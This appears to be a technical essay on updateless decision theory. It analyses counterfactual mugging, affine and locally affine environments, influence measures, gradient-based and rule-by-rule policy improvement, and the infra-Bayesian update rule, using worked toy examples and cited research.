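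With two actions, two observations and n = 10, the first figure is 2^1035, or about 4 × 10^311, and the second is 2^22, or about 4.2 million. The second figure is higher than necessary, because two probabilities that add up to 1 can be specified with one number, and this applies to both the actions and the observations. Each of the 1,023 decision points therefore needs one constant and 1,023 multipliers, for a total of 1,047,552 numbers. At n = 5, the exact count is 992, while the full table has about 67 billion entries.

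The growth is still exponential, and the rough formula gives 4.6 × 10^18 at n = 30. The assumption also covers only one observation at a time. The probability of a whole history is a product of n such terms, so expected utility is generally not affine, and the best policy can still be hard to find.

### Measuring influence

With two actions and two observations, both labelled 0 and 1, the formula becomes simpler. Let π(h′) now stand for the probability of action 1 at h′. The probability that the next observation after h is a 1 is

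c_h + Σ m_h(h′) × π(h′), summed over every decision point h′.

The constant c_h is the probability of a 1 after h if the agent always plays action 0. The number m_h(h′) is the signed influence of the decision at h′ on the probability of a 1 after h. It is positive if playing action 1 at h′ makes a 1 more likely and negative if it makes a 1 less likely. The influence measure of h assigns each h′ the absolute value of m_h(h′). If that value is 0.03, switching actions at h′ changes the probability of a 1 after h by three percentage points, whatever the agent does elsewhere.

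In counterfactual mugging, the decision on tails has an influence of 2p − 1 on what happens after heads, where p is the predictor's accuracy. The influence is 1 for a perfect predictor, 0 for one that guesses at random, and 0.1 for one that is right 55 per cent of the time, which is the accuracy at which paying breaks even.

Strong local affineness limits the total influence that the agent's decisions can have on any one observation. To make a 1 after h as likely as possible, the agent plays action 1 at each decision whose influence on h is positive and action 0 at each decision whose influence is negative. Doing the opposite makes a 1 as unlikely as possible. The gap between the two probabilities is the sum of the absolute values of all the influences on h. Since both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, this sum can't exceed 1. At n = 10, the agent has 1,023 decisions, so the average size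 of their influence on any one observation is less than 0.001.

The same algebra shows that every strongly locally affine environment with two actions and two observations has the same probabilities as a certain kind of predictor. Before showing each observation, this predictor picks at most one decision point at random, choosing h′ with probability equal to its influence. If it picks one, it runs the agent there once and makes the observation depend only on the agent's action there. Otherwise, it ignores the agent and draws the observation from fixed probabilities. Every predictor of this kind is also strongly locally affine.

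### Outgrowing early commitments

Influence measures make it possible to say when an updateless agent stays bound by what it believed at the very start.

Let μ(h) be the probability of reaching h if the agent follows some default policy. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so by changing its action at h′, the agent can change its expected utility through the observation after h by at most about μ(h) times the influence of h′ on h. The agent is certain to pass through the start, so for the first observation this limit is the influence of h′ on the start. The action's ordinary effects, on what happens after h′, can change expected utility by at most μ(h′). These limits suggest that the agent can roughly judge what to aim for by comparing the probability of its present situation, μ(h′), with that situation's influence on the start. If the probability is much larger, the agent should mostly try to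 make its present situation go well, and if the influence is much larger, it should mostly try to improve its prospects at the start.

For example, suppose the observations are fair coin tosses and a decision has an influence of 0.03 on the start. After five tosses, the agent's situation has probability 1/32, or about 0.031, which is slightly larger than the influence. After six, the probability is about 0.016, which is smaller than the influence.

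The result of the test depends on the default policy. Suppose Alice has threatened to retaliate if Bob steals from her. Bob steals with probability 0.5 if she would let it pass and 0.05 if she would retaliate, so her reaction has an influence of 0.45 on whether he steals. If her default is to retaliate, a theft has probability 0.05, and the effect on the start far outweighs her situation after the theft. If her default is to let it pass, a theft has probability 0.5, and her situation after the theft slightly outweighs the effect on the start.

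The test also ignores the size of the stakes. In counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, heads and tails each have probability one half, and paying on tails affects the outcome on heads with an influence of 1. The two sides of the test are therefore equal, and the decision depends on the amounts, 10 dollars lost on tails and 100 dollars gained on heads. A full calculation would add up the effects through every situation, weighted by probability and stakes.

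For an agent that goes on receiving observations indefinitely, there is a natural condition for outgrowing early mistakes. Let h_i be the first i observations of an infinite history, and let b be any fixed early situation, such as the start. The condition is that, for every infinite history and every b,

(1/N) × Σ |m_b(h_i)| / μ(h_i), summed from i = 0 to N, tends to 0 as N grows.

Each term is the ratio of influence on b to the probability of the present situation. When the ratio is at least 1, the commitment made at b may govern the decision, and the term adds at least 1 to the sum. So if the average ratio tends to 0, the share of moments with a ratio of at least 1 also tends to 0. The agent may still keep its early commitments, but they govern a shrinking share of its decisions.

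Strong local affineness comes close to guaranteeing this. If the histories come from μ, the expected ratio at step i is Σ μ(h) × |m_b(h)| / μ(h), summed over the histories of length i. The probabilities cancel, leaving the total influence that decisions at step i have on b. Summed over all steps, this influence is at most 1. So for any b, the expected number of steps with a ratio of 1 or more is at most 1, and with probability 1 the ratio's average over the steps so far tends to 0.

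Unlikely histories can be exceptions. Suppose the observations behave like fair coin tosses under the default policy, and the first observation depends only on what the agent would do after unbroken runs of 1s, with an influence of 1/((i+1)(i+2)) for a run of length i. These influences add up to 1, so the environment is allowed. After twenty 1s in a row, the influence is 1/462, while the probability of such a run is about one in a million. An agent that saw only 1s would keep deferring to the start for as long as the run lasted.

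The guarantee also applies to each early situation separately. No single situation, including the start, can keep governing the agent's decisions, but many of them together might. After a thousand observations the agent has passed through a thousand earlier situations, and each may have its own unit of influence. The agent could therefore spend nearly all its time honouring past commitments, for instance if each observation depended on what the agent was going to do next.

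### Approximating other environments

Many environments are not affine, but an agent can approximate them with ones that are. It picks a default policy, calculates how fast each observation's probability changes with small changes in each action probability, and assumes that those rates hold for every policy. This replaces the environment with its tangent at the default policy. The result is a locally affine environment, which can be described as briefly as any other affine environment.

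Suppose that in counterfactual mugging Omega runs the agent's program three times, each with fresh random numbers, and acts on the majority result. An agent that pays with probability x then gets the 100 dollars after heads with probability 3x² − 2x³, which changes at the rate 6x − 6x². If the default is x = ½, the rate is 1.5 and the tangent is 1.5x − 0.25. The tangent is accurate near the default. At x = 0.6 it gives 0.65, against a true value of 0.648. But at x = 1 it gives 1.25, which is not a probability. The approximation is therefore only locally affine, not strongly affine, and the limit on total influence no longer applies.

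A worse problem arises if the agent's default is never to pay. The rate at x = 0 is zero, so the tangent puts the chance of a reward at zero for every probability of paying, and the agent sees no reason to start. Differentiating misses any gain that depends on a large change in behaviour. It also requires the agent to know its own default policy, including what it would do in situations it never reaches.

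Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, describe a game in which assuming that effects add up causes a severe loss. They designed it to show that some learning agents never settle on a policy. The agent has three actions, and their rewards include a bonus that is available only if the agent plays each action with probability above one quarter. Mixing the three equally earns about 2.03 on average, while any policy that plays some action less than a quarter of the time earns less than 1/3. At those policies the bonus is zero and stays zero under small changes, so a linear approximation there omits it.

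Influence can exceed 1 by an amount that depends on how many answers the environment combines. An environment has degree d if its formula for the next observation multiplies at most d action probabilities, so affine environments have degree 1. *On the sum of the L1 influences of bounded functions* (Filmus, Hatami and colleagues, 2014) proves a result about polynomials of yes-or-no choices. This result implies that the influences on one observation add up to at most d² at any deterministic default policy. If the default policy instead tosses a fair coin at every decision point, an inequality that the paper builds on lowers the limit to d.

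The d² limit is close to the best possible. Suppose a predictor finds the fraction q of 1,000 situations in which the agent plays action 1, and shows a 1 with probability (2q − 1)². This polynomial has degree 2, so the limit is 4. If the agent's default is always to play action 1, switching the action in any one situation lowers the probability of a 1 by about 0.004, so the influences add up to almost 4. But the probability can't fall by more than 1, and it reaches zero after 500 switches and then rises again.

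The environment that punishes any deviation from a fixed policy π* has the highest degree, because it combines every decision the agent might make. Suppose an agent that randomises gets the good first observation with the probability that all its answers match π*. At n = 10, with π* as the default, each of the 1,023 decisions has an influence of 1 on this probability. For a policy that deviates everywhere, the tangent therefore gives a probability of 1 − 1,023 = −1,022.

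An agent that started with this belief would never abandon it. The agent's influence on the start would be at least as large as the probability of any situation it was in, so the test would always favour sticking to π*. Later evidence could not change this, because an updateless agent in a situation the belief ruled out would still care about how its action there affected the first observation.

Strong local affineness excludes this environment. The closest environment it allows spreads a single unit of influence over all 1,023 decisions, so that the chance of the good first observation is the fraction of decision points where the agent agrees with π*. Each decision has an influence of 1/1,023. If the default policy agrees with π* half the time and the later observations are fair coin tosses, every decision point has a probability of at least 1/512, so by the rough test the agent's own situation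 always matters more. The environment could instead put the whole unit on one decision, but then it could not affect the others. A belief that the agent can never test may therefore still influence its decisions, but only up to a fixed total.

Tangents don't always produce such a trap. When the tangent is taken at a default policy that tosses a coin at every decision point, each decision's influence on the start is only 2^−1022, so the approximation treats the punishing environment as if it did not respond to the agent. The agent then avoids the trap but has no prospect of finding π*.

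### Which predictors fit the assumption

Predictors that sample a single answer fit this assumption well. Bell and colleagues point out that reading an agent's exact action probabilities off its source code may not be feasible, but a predictor can always estimate them by running the code. They use this kind of dependence to model Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds a small prize. The predictor has put a large prize in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. In their version, the probability that the large prize is there equals the agent's probability of taking only the opaque box, so the decision has an influence of 1.

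Whether a problem is affine can depend on what the agent observes. Bell and colleagues also model Death in Damascus, in which the agent stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, and Death waits where it expects to find the agent, choosing each city with the same probability as the agent does. If the agent stays with probability x and observes only whether it survives, its probability of dying is x² + (1 − x)², which is not affine. If the agent first observes which city it is in, its probability of meeting Death there is affine in both cases: x in Damascus and 1 − x in Aleppo.

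Predictors that react to a combination of answers usually break the assumption. If a predictor has no randomness of its own, switching one answer of a deterministic policy either changes its reaction completely or not at all, so every influence in an affine environment is 0 or 1. Since the influences can't add up to more than 1, at most one decision can affect the reaction. This is a standard fact about yes-or-no functions, and *A Survey of Cameron-Liebler Sets and Low Degree Boolean Functions* (2024) notes that if such a function is almost affine, it is also close to one that depends on a single input.

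Allowing products of a few answers doesn't help much. The survey gives a 1994 theorem by Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy that a yes-or-no function of degree d depends on at most d × 2^(d−1) inputs, which is 4 for degree 2 and 12 for degree 3. If a predictor's fixed reaction depended on all 1,023 decisions at n = 10, its degree would have to be at least 8.

Safety tests are a practical example of combined answers. In some of the simulation problems of Tewolde and colleagues, a tester tries an agent in several scenarios and deploys it only if it behaves well in all of them. They suggest testing a self-driving car in the city, on the highway, off-road and in bad weather. If the tester runs each scenario once, the chance of deployment is the product of four probabilities. Behaving well in the city rather than badly raises that chance by 0.729 if the car behaves well 90 per cent of the time in each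 of the other tests, but by only 0.125 if it does so half the time.

Even a predictor that samples only one answer can break the assumption if it remembers the result. Suppose Omega runs the agent once, gives it a hint about the answer that is right 90 per cent of the time, and later reveals the answer. If the agent plays action 1 with probability x, then after a hint of "1" the revealed answer is 1 with probability 0.9x / (0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)). Raising x from 0.1 to 0.5 increases this probability from 0.5 to 0.9, but raising x by the same amount again, to 0.9, increases it only to about 0.99. Observations often share a hidden cause, so the assumption may fail in this way more often than through elaborate combinations of answers.

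The approximation also fails for predictors with a sharp cut-off, like the 99 per cent one described earlier. Small changes have no effect at most defaults, and at the cut-off itself the rate of change is undefined.

This approach also assumes that someone can supply the influences. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* is part of a LessWrong series on UDT1.01, an unfinished updateless procedure for agents with limited computing power. It describes affine environments as the standard model and notes that they make things easier partly because how each decision affects each observation is an objective fact. An agent that has to work out the influences itself may reach different answers in different situations, and its decisions could then work against one another even though they serve the same goal.

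In everyday settings, the assumption is probably a fair approximation over small ranges and a poor one over large ones. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on the agent's policy. A self-driving car's surroundings mostly respond to what it does, but drivers who know that such cars are timid may cut in front of them more often. If each driver judged the cars by a single encounter, this effect would be affine. If drivers change their behaviour only after many encounters, the effect looks more like Omega's majority vote. There, the influence is largest for an agent that behaves each way about half the time, and it disappears for one that always behaves the same way.

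## Improving the policy one action at a time

Even in an affine environment, expected utility can curve as the policy changes. The Surprise Game, a toy problem, shows how this happens with a single decision.

### The Surprise Game

The agent can take a safe reward worth 0.5 or fight a monster for its hoard. A fight is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is good at guessing what the agent will do, and the probability that it is prepared equals the probability p that the agent fights. The agent's expected utility is therefore

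(1 − p) × 0.5 + p(1 − p) × 1 + p² × 0 = −p² + 0.5p + 0.5.

The slope, 0.5 − 2p, is zero at p = 1/4, where the expected utility is 0.5625. Never fighting and fighting half the time are each worth 0.5, and always fighting is worth 0.

The probability of each observation in this game is affine in p. The agent finds itself in a fight with probability p, and once there it wins with probability 1 − p. But it must both start a fight and win it to collect the hoard, so it collects the hoard with probability p(1 − p), which is quadratic in p. When there are many decisions, the best policy can be too hard to find, and a builder may have to accept one that no small change improves.

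Such a policy is a causal equilibrium. Jessica Taylor described the same condition in a 2016 forum post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, for an agent that is unsure which of its runs it is in. Suppose the monster prepares by running the agent's program once, and the agent can't tell whether it is in that simulation or in the real encounter. If it is in the real encounter, fighting gains (1 − p) − 0.5 over playing safe. If it is in the simulation, fighting puts the monster on guard, which lowers the real agent's payoff by 1 whenever it fights, or by p on average. The two effects add up to 0.5 − 2p, which is the slope. An agent that ignored the simulation would see a gain from fighting more until p reached one half, where it does no better than an agent that never fights.

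Taylor presents this condition as a possible route to polynomial-time algorithms, although policies that are far from optimal can also meet it.

### Following the gradient

The gradient is the list of slopes of expected utility, one for each action probability in the policy. Gradient ascent uses it as follows:

1. The agent starts with a guess at its whole policy, including what it would do in situations it may never reach.
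2. For each decision point, it works out how fast expected utility would rise if it played each action slightly more often there and changed nothing else.
3. It moves the guess a small step in the direction of the rise, keeping all probabilities between 0 and 1.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops moving, and then acts on what the guess prescribes for its actual history.

In the Surprise Game, with a step of 0.2 times the slope, a guess of p = 0.8 moves to 0.58, then to 0.448, and reaches about 0.253 after ten steps. Each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 1/4.

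Influences make the slopes easy to calculate. In a locally affine environment with two actions and two observations, the slope for playing action 1 more often at h′ is

Σ P(h | π) × m_h(h′) × [V(h1) − V(h0)], summed over every decision point h.

Here P(h | π) is the probability of reaching h, m_h(h′) is the signed influence of the decision at h′ on the observation after h, and V(h1) and V(h0) are the expected utilities after that observation is 1 or 0. So an influence matters a lot when the agent is likely to reach h and V(h1) and V(h0) differ greatly. At n = 10, calculating all 1,023 slopes takes only about two million multiplications.

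An agent that has a game tree instead of a table of influences can also compute all the slopes quickly. Tewolde and colleagues note in their 2026 study that this takes one pass down the tree to find the probability of reaching each point and one pass back up to find the values, so the time is proportional to the size of the tree. The number of steps gradient ascent needs to get within ε of a stopping point grows only as a fixed power of 1/ε.

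Like the tangent approximation, this method requires the agent to know its own policy. For example, whether it should give up a safe reward for a difficult opportunity depends on how likely it is to exploit that opportunity later.

### Playing the better action outright

A cruder procedure computes the gradient only once. The agent forms a belief about what it tends to do in every situation, calculates the slopes for its actual history, and plays the action with the steepest slope. In the Surprise Game, it fights if it believes p is below 1/4 and takes the safe reward if it believes p is above 1/4.

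This looks risky, because a slope describes only small changes. Tewolde and colleagues warn in the 2024 paper that first-order estimates can give unreasonable payoffs far from the current policy. At p = 0.1, the expected utility is 0.54 and the slope is 0.3, so the straight-line estimate for always fighting is 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.81, while the true value is 0.

The procedure can still work if the agent predicts itself accurately. An agent that always believed p = 0.1 would always fight, so a competent predictor would raise the belief. Once the belief passed 1/4, the agent would stop fighting and the predictor would have to lower it again. The belief can be accurate only if it hovers around 1/4, falling just below on about a quarter of occasions. The agent fights on those occasions, without using any random numbers.

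Logical inductors behave like this when they price a sentence that refers to its own price, such as "the price of this sentence is below 1/4". If the price were reliably below 1/4, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it, and if the price were reliably above, they would profit by selling. So the price settles near 1/4, and no fast trader can predict whether the next day's price will be above or below it.

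If that last condition fails, the agent can do worse than by never fighting. Suppose the agent's belief is the fraction of past rounds in which it fought, and it plays safe when the fraction is exactly 1/4. It fights in round 1, then in round 6, and in every fourth round after that. Against a monster that knows only the overall frequency, it averages 9/16. But a monster that notices the pattern will prepare in exactly the rounds when the agent fights, and the agent's average drops to 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.375, compared with 0.5 for never fighting.

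A logical inductor would learn such a pattern too, since a trader who bet on every fourth round would profit until the pattern broke down. The inductor would not help against a monster with much more computing power, which could run the agent's program to the end and see what it does. The agent therefore needs to predict its own behaviour about as well as anyone else does, while allowing for the effect of those predictions on what it does. Since a logical inductor's guarantees cover only the long run, an agent that plays once, early on, may end up on either side of 1/4 for no good reason.

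### Where small improvements stop

In the game with two copies of the agent, let x and y be the probabilities that copy 1 and copy 2 answer A. Expected utility, counting both prizes, is 20(x + y − 2xy). The slopes are

20(1 − 2y) for copy 1 and 20(1 − 2x) for copy 2.

At x = y = ½ both slopes are zero and the agent expects 10 dollars. Gradient ascent that starts there never moves, although either pair of coordinated answers earns 20 dollars.

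The point is not a maximum, because expected utility rises to 10.40 dollars if copy 1 answers A with probability 0.6 and copy 2 with probability 0.4, and it keeps rising in that direction. The gain is proportional to the square of the change, so it can't be detected from the slopes at the point. Almost any starting guess with x and y unequal eventually leads to 20 dollars, provided that both copies start from the same guess. If each copy draws its own guess, copy 1 may arrive at "1 gives A, 2 gives B" while copy 2 arrives at the reverse, and then both answer A.

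Playing an action outright can be even worse. If the agent's beliefs about the two copies always move together, the copies always give the same answer and earn nothing, even though the agent may be correct that each copy answers A about half the time. The slopes are calculated as if the copies' answers were independent, but here they are perfectly correlated.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study the same structure with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they go to the same place. If both taxis must follow the same rule, the best they can do is toss coins, for an average of 1.5. The paper proves that when players with a common payoff reach a local optimum among such shared rules, none of them can gain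 by changing its own behaviour alone, however large the change. But it also shows that in a broad class of games, a local optimum that involves randomising is unstable once the players can change together and in different ways, so a slight asymmetry between the taxis is enough to move them away from tossing coins.

Other stopping points leave the agent with a worse policy than the best available. For example, suppose an absentminded driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second, and 2 for driving past both. If the driver continues with probability x at each exit, the expected utility is 1 − x + 2x². This falls until x = 1/4 and then rises, so a driver who starts below 1/4 ends up always leaving at the first exit, for a utility of 1, even though always continuing would give 2. Accurate self-prediction doesn't help, because a driver who expects to exit will exit,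 which makes the prediction correct.

### Bad stopping points in large policy spaces

The main argument for gradient methods is that the policy space is large. A stopping point is a local maximum only if every direction leads down, and with thousands of directions, at least one probably leads up. People who train neural networks adjust millions of numbers by gradient methods and usually get good results. On this view, an updateless agent with a large policy space should usually find a good policy too.

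This is only an analogy, and policy spaces have features that weaken it. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the search can stop at a deterministic policy just because no single change of action improves it. Suppose Omega assigned a random payoff to every deterministic policy over N decisions with two actions each. Each policy would have a 1/(N + 1) chance of beating all N policies that differ from it in one action. On average, the search could then stop at 16 of the 128 policies when n = 3 (N = 7), and at about 2,048 of the 32,768 when n = 4 (N = 15). The share of policies that are stopping points shrinks as N grows, but their number grows almost as fast as the number of policies.

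Real environments are not random in this way, and effects that roughly add up make the search much easier. The search can fail when a higher payoff requires many decisions to change at once. Emmons and colleagues give the example of ten robots that earn 1 if all of them play a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays b and the other nine play c, and nothing otherwise. If all ten play a, any small change lowers the expected payoff. The same would be true if the better combination earned 1,000, because robots that each stray from a with a small probability δ reach that combination with a probability of roughly δ^10, and adding robots makes it even harder to reach.

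The tests of gradient ascent by Zheng and colleagues give the optimistic view some support, but only for small games.

### Replacing one rule at a time

Statisticians have studied a related method for decision makers who can't remember everything. Lauritzen and Nilsson's *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001) describes these decision makers' problems with limited-memory influence diagrams, which are networks of chance events, decisions and payoffs. The arrows into a decision show exactly what the decision maker knows at that point. A policy consists of one rule for each decision.

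Single policy updating picks one decision, holds the rules for all the others fixed, and replaces that decision's rule with the best possible one. It does this for each decision in turn and stops when a full round brings no gain. The method must eventually stop if it always chooses a deterministic rule, because expected utility never falls and there are finitely many deterministic rules.

Their example is a pig breeder who sells each pig after four months, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. Once a month for three months, a vet tests the pig and can give it an injection for 100 kroner. The breeder keeps no records, so each decision depends only on that month's test. If the breeder injects at random, a pig brings in 644 kroner on average. The updates then go as follows:

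| Decision updated | New rule | Expected value (kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Inject if the test is positive | 667 |
| Month 2 | Inject if the test is positive | 690 |
| Month 1 | Never inject | 727 |

Another round changes nothing. Checking all 64 deterministic policies confirms that this one is the best. A breeder with complete records could get 729.

Lauritzen and Nilsson also show how to judge a policy when a full check is impossible. They give the breeder enough extra information, including whether the pig was really ill the month before, that the new problem can be solved exactly. Its best policy is worth 732 kroner. Extra information can't lower the value of the best policy, so the policy worth 727 kroner in the original problem is at most 5 kroner short of the best one there.

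The method is guaranteed to find the best policy if the agent can settle its decisions one by one. The agent can settle a decision if, given what it knows and does there, also taking into account what it knows and does at its other decisions wouldn't help predict the payoffs that this decision can affect. The best rule for this decision is then the same whatever the other rules are, so the agent can fix it, treat it as part of the environment and look for the next decision of this kind. If the agent can settle every decision this way, one pass in the right order is enough. The pass has to start from a policy that gives every action a positive probability, because otherwise the agent might fix a poor rule for situations that its current policy never produces.

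Problems with perfect memory always meet the condition, and the pass is then backward induction. Counterfactual mugging meets it because it contains only one decision. The game with two copies does not, since the value of copy 2's answer depends on an answer it can't see. The method still happens to solve this game from equal odds. Copy 1 is indifferent but has to pick a deterministic rule, say A, after which B is clearly best for copy 2. Taking turns breaks the tie that stops gradient ascent. In the game with the $10 and $20 prizes, the method also finds the better policy from equal odds, but it changes nothing if it starts from the policy where both versions take $10.

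A more basic limit is that each decision in such a diagram has its own rule. In the Surprise Game, the simulated run and the real run would be two decisions. The updates could settle on playing safe in the simulation and fighting in reality, for a utility of 1, but an agent that can't tell the two runs apart can't follow that policy. If the method uses the same rule for both decisions but considers only deterministic rules, it gets 0.5 instead of the 9/16 available with a randomized rule.

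### Coordinating by random sampling

Another way to escape from poor stopping points is to accept some changes for the worse. Treat the versions of the agent at different decision points as players who share a utility function, and let them hold a long series of practice rounds:

1. Each version starts with a random action.
2. In every later round, a shared random number selects one version.
3. The selected version redraws its action at random with probability exp(−α(U − U_min)), where U is the utility of the last round, U_min is the lowest possible utility and α is a fixed positive number. Otherwise it keeps its action, as all the other versions do.
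4. The last practice round determines what the agent actually does.

Versions stay longer at good combinations of actions than at bad ones. In the long run, the probability of finding them at a given combination is proportional to exp(αU), wherever they started. With a large enough α, nearly all the probability is on the best combinations. Each version changes only its own action and never has to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

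Suppose two players get 10 if both choose "high", 5 if both choose "low", and nothing if they differ. If both choose "low", neither gains by switching alone, so single policy updating would stay there. In the long run, sampling with α = 1 has both players choosing "high" about 99.3 per cent of the time, but players who start at "low" need about 600 rounds on average to get there. Raising α to 2 increases the long-run figure to 99.995 per cent and the average number of rounds to about 88,000.

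The method depends on shared preferences. In a prisoner's dilemma, where the players have different preferences, it leads both to defect. Versions of an updateless agent share preferences because they all judge by the same prior, whereas versions that had updated would each care only about their own branch.

Time is the greater obstacle. The proof that sampling comes close to the best utility uses an α that grows as the number of players rises and as the gap between the best and second-best combinations narrows. For 1,023 decisions with two actions each, utilities between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.01, the proof requires an α of about 71,600 to get within 0.001 of the best utility. A smaller value might be enough in practice. With α at 71,600, however, a version whose last round was worth 0.5 would redraw with probability exp(−35,800), so the search would effectively never leave the first tolerable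 policy it found.

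## Replacing the unreached branches with a summary

The methods so far work on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations it will never see. But by the time it acts, the agent has reached one particular history h and only has to choose what to do from there. Reducing everything that happens in the unreached branches to a few numbers would save a great deal of computation.

### Two numbers to carry forward

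The expected utility of any policy splits into a part from h and a part from everywhere else:

EU = λ × V + b.

Here λ is the probability of reaching h, and V is the expected utility given that the agent reaches it. The term b is the contribution of the branches that don't reach h, which is (1 − λ) times the expected utility in those branches.

An agent that updates in the standard way keeps V and discards λ and b. This does no harm in an ordinary environment, because the action at h changes only V. In counterfactual mugging, λ is ½ after tails, but b is 50 dollars if the agent is a payer and 0 if it is a refuser. An agent that kept track of b would count this difference and pay. But to use b, the agent has to know how its choice on tails affects what happens after heads, which is the hard part of the original problem.

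Infra-Bayesianism, published in 2020 by Vanessa Kosoy and a researcher who posts as Diffractor, keeps b fixed by using several environments instead of one. The agent has a set of environments with no probabilities assigned to them. It scores each policy by its expected utility in the environment that is worst for that policy, and picks the policy with the best score. The theory was meant for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. Such an agent might know only that every other digit it sees will be 0, and its set would then contain every environment with that property.

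Each environment in the set reacts only to the actions the agent actually takes. But which environment is worst can depend on the whole policy, so a choice in one branch can still affect the agent's prospects in another.

### The update rule

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa use an example with two environments to show why the agent has to carry b forward. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

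The best policy is to say "tails" every time. It is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the correct side every time is worth 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent drops the tails branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Its earlier self did have a preference. The agent recovers this preference by remembering that the tails branch, where it would have said "tails", contributed 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS:

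- Say "heads": ½ × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and ½ × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.25
- Say "tails": ½ × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and ½ × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.5

In general, the agent stores each environment e as a triple (λ, e, b), which starts out as (1, e, 0). When it observes h, it replaces the triple with

(λ × P(h), e after h, b + λ × P(not h) × E[U | not h]).

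It does this separately for every environment in the set. The numbers λ shrink with each observation, so rescaling them can be useful, but the agent must apply the same shift and the same factor to all the environments. If it rescaled each one separately, as a standard update does, it would lose the information that determined the answer in the example above.

This rule is dynamically consistent, so the agent's earlier self never wants to overrule its later self. If we hold fixed what the agent does everywhere except after h, then λV + b in each environment equals the expected utility of the whole policy as calculated at the start. Any plan for what to do after h therefore has the same minimum over the environments, and so the same score, before and after the observation.

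### Counterfactual mugging with two environments

The environments in the set react only to the agent's actions, but Omega reacts to what the agent would do. To represent Omega, the agent builds a prediction into each environment. In one, Omega expects the agent to pay and gives it 100 dollars after heads, while in the other, Omega expects it to refuse and gives it nothing. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives an unlimited imaginary reward, which Diffractor and Kosoy call Nirvana. The reward's only purpose is to exclude environments with wrong predictions from the worst-case calculation.

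Before the toss, paying is worth 45 dollars where Omega expects payment and an unlimited amount where it expects refusal, so its worst case is 45. Refusing is worth an unlimited amount where Omega expects payment and 0 where it expects refusal, so its worst case is 0. After tails, λ is ½ in both environments and the carried terms are 50 and 0:

| Environment | Carried term b | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
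| Omega expects payment | 50 | 50 − 5 = 45 | unlimited |
| Omega expects refusal | 0 | unlimited | 0 |
| Worst case | | 45 | 0 |

The agent still prefers to pay, by the same margin as before the coin fell. Without the carried terms, the worst cases would be −5 for paying and 0 for refusing, so it would refuse. Planning for the worst doesn't make the agent pessimistic here, because each policy has only one environment with a finite value, the one where Omega predicts correctly.

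The device works only if an agent that Omega has misjudged has some chance of showing that the prediction was wrong. In counterfactual mugging that chance is one half. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, one box always holds 1 dollar, and the predictor puts 100 dollars in the second if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. If the predictor always carries out its plan but wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the second box empty. The agent then never sees that box full and can't contradict the prediction. The worst case for a policy of taking only the second box when it is full is therefore 1 dollar, the same as for always taking both.

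If the predictor instead fills or empties the box by mistake 1 per cent of the time, the agent has a small chance of seeing a full box, and an unlimited reward is enough to exclude the wrong prediction from the worst case. A finite reward would have to be nearly 10,000 dollars. In counterfactual mugging, a reward of 90 dollars would be enough.

Finite rewards still have advantages. With an unlimited reward, the agent can't consider policies that randomise, because an agent that pays half the time contradicts both predictions some of the time and so appears to earn an unlimited amount in both environments. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore allow only deterministic policies and treat any random number generator as part of the environment. An unlimited reward also makes it dangerous to leave out an environment. If the agent forgot the one where Omega expects refusal, refusing would contradict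 every remaining prediction and appear to earn an unlimited amount.

Diffractor derived Nirvana from the mathematics of updating on one's own action, though its inventors had first presented it as a trick. An action that contradicts every environment in the set leaves the agent with an empty set, and the minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention. If utilities can't exceed 1, the same derivation gives a reward of 1. Diffractor prefers that version because an unlimited reward can outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

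To handle perfect predictors of the transparent kind, the theory has to be generalized so that the agent keeps a separate set of possible outcomes for each policy. Given a single policy-dependent environment, this agent chooses the same policy as UDT1.1, as long as changes to its behaviour in the very distant future make little difference now. A predictor that looks at the next hundred rounds meets this condition, but one that fills a box only for agents who will take one box forever does not.

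### What the agent still has to know

To calculate λ and b, the agent needs to know its own policy in the branches it didn't reach, but not what it will do after h, since it is still deciding that. In the example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, suppose the agent would have mistakenly said "heads" after tails. The carried term for COPY then falls from 0.5 to 0, and the best answer after heads changes from "tails" to "heads". So an agent that is wrong about what it would have done in another branch may choose wrongly in the one it reached. With two actions, two observations and n = 10, an agent that has seen one observation has to know what it would have done at the 511 decision points that follow the other one.

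The set of environments can also be enormous. Counterfactual mugging needs two because the agent has two policies. The general recipe writes each possible policy into its own environment, which makes about 2.1 billion at n = 5, and the agent can't safely leave any out. So the update rule makes an updateless agent's later decisions agree with its earlier ones, but doesn't by itself make the best policy easier to find.

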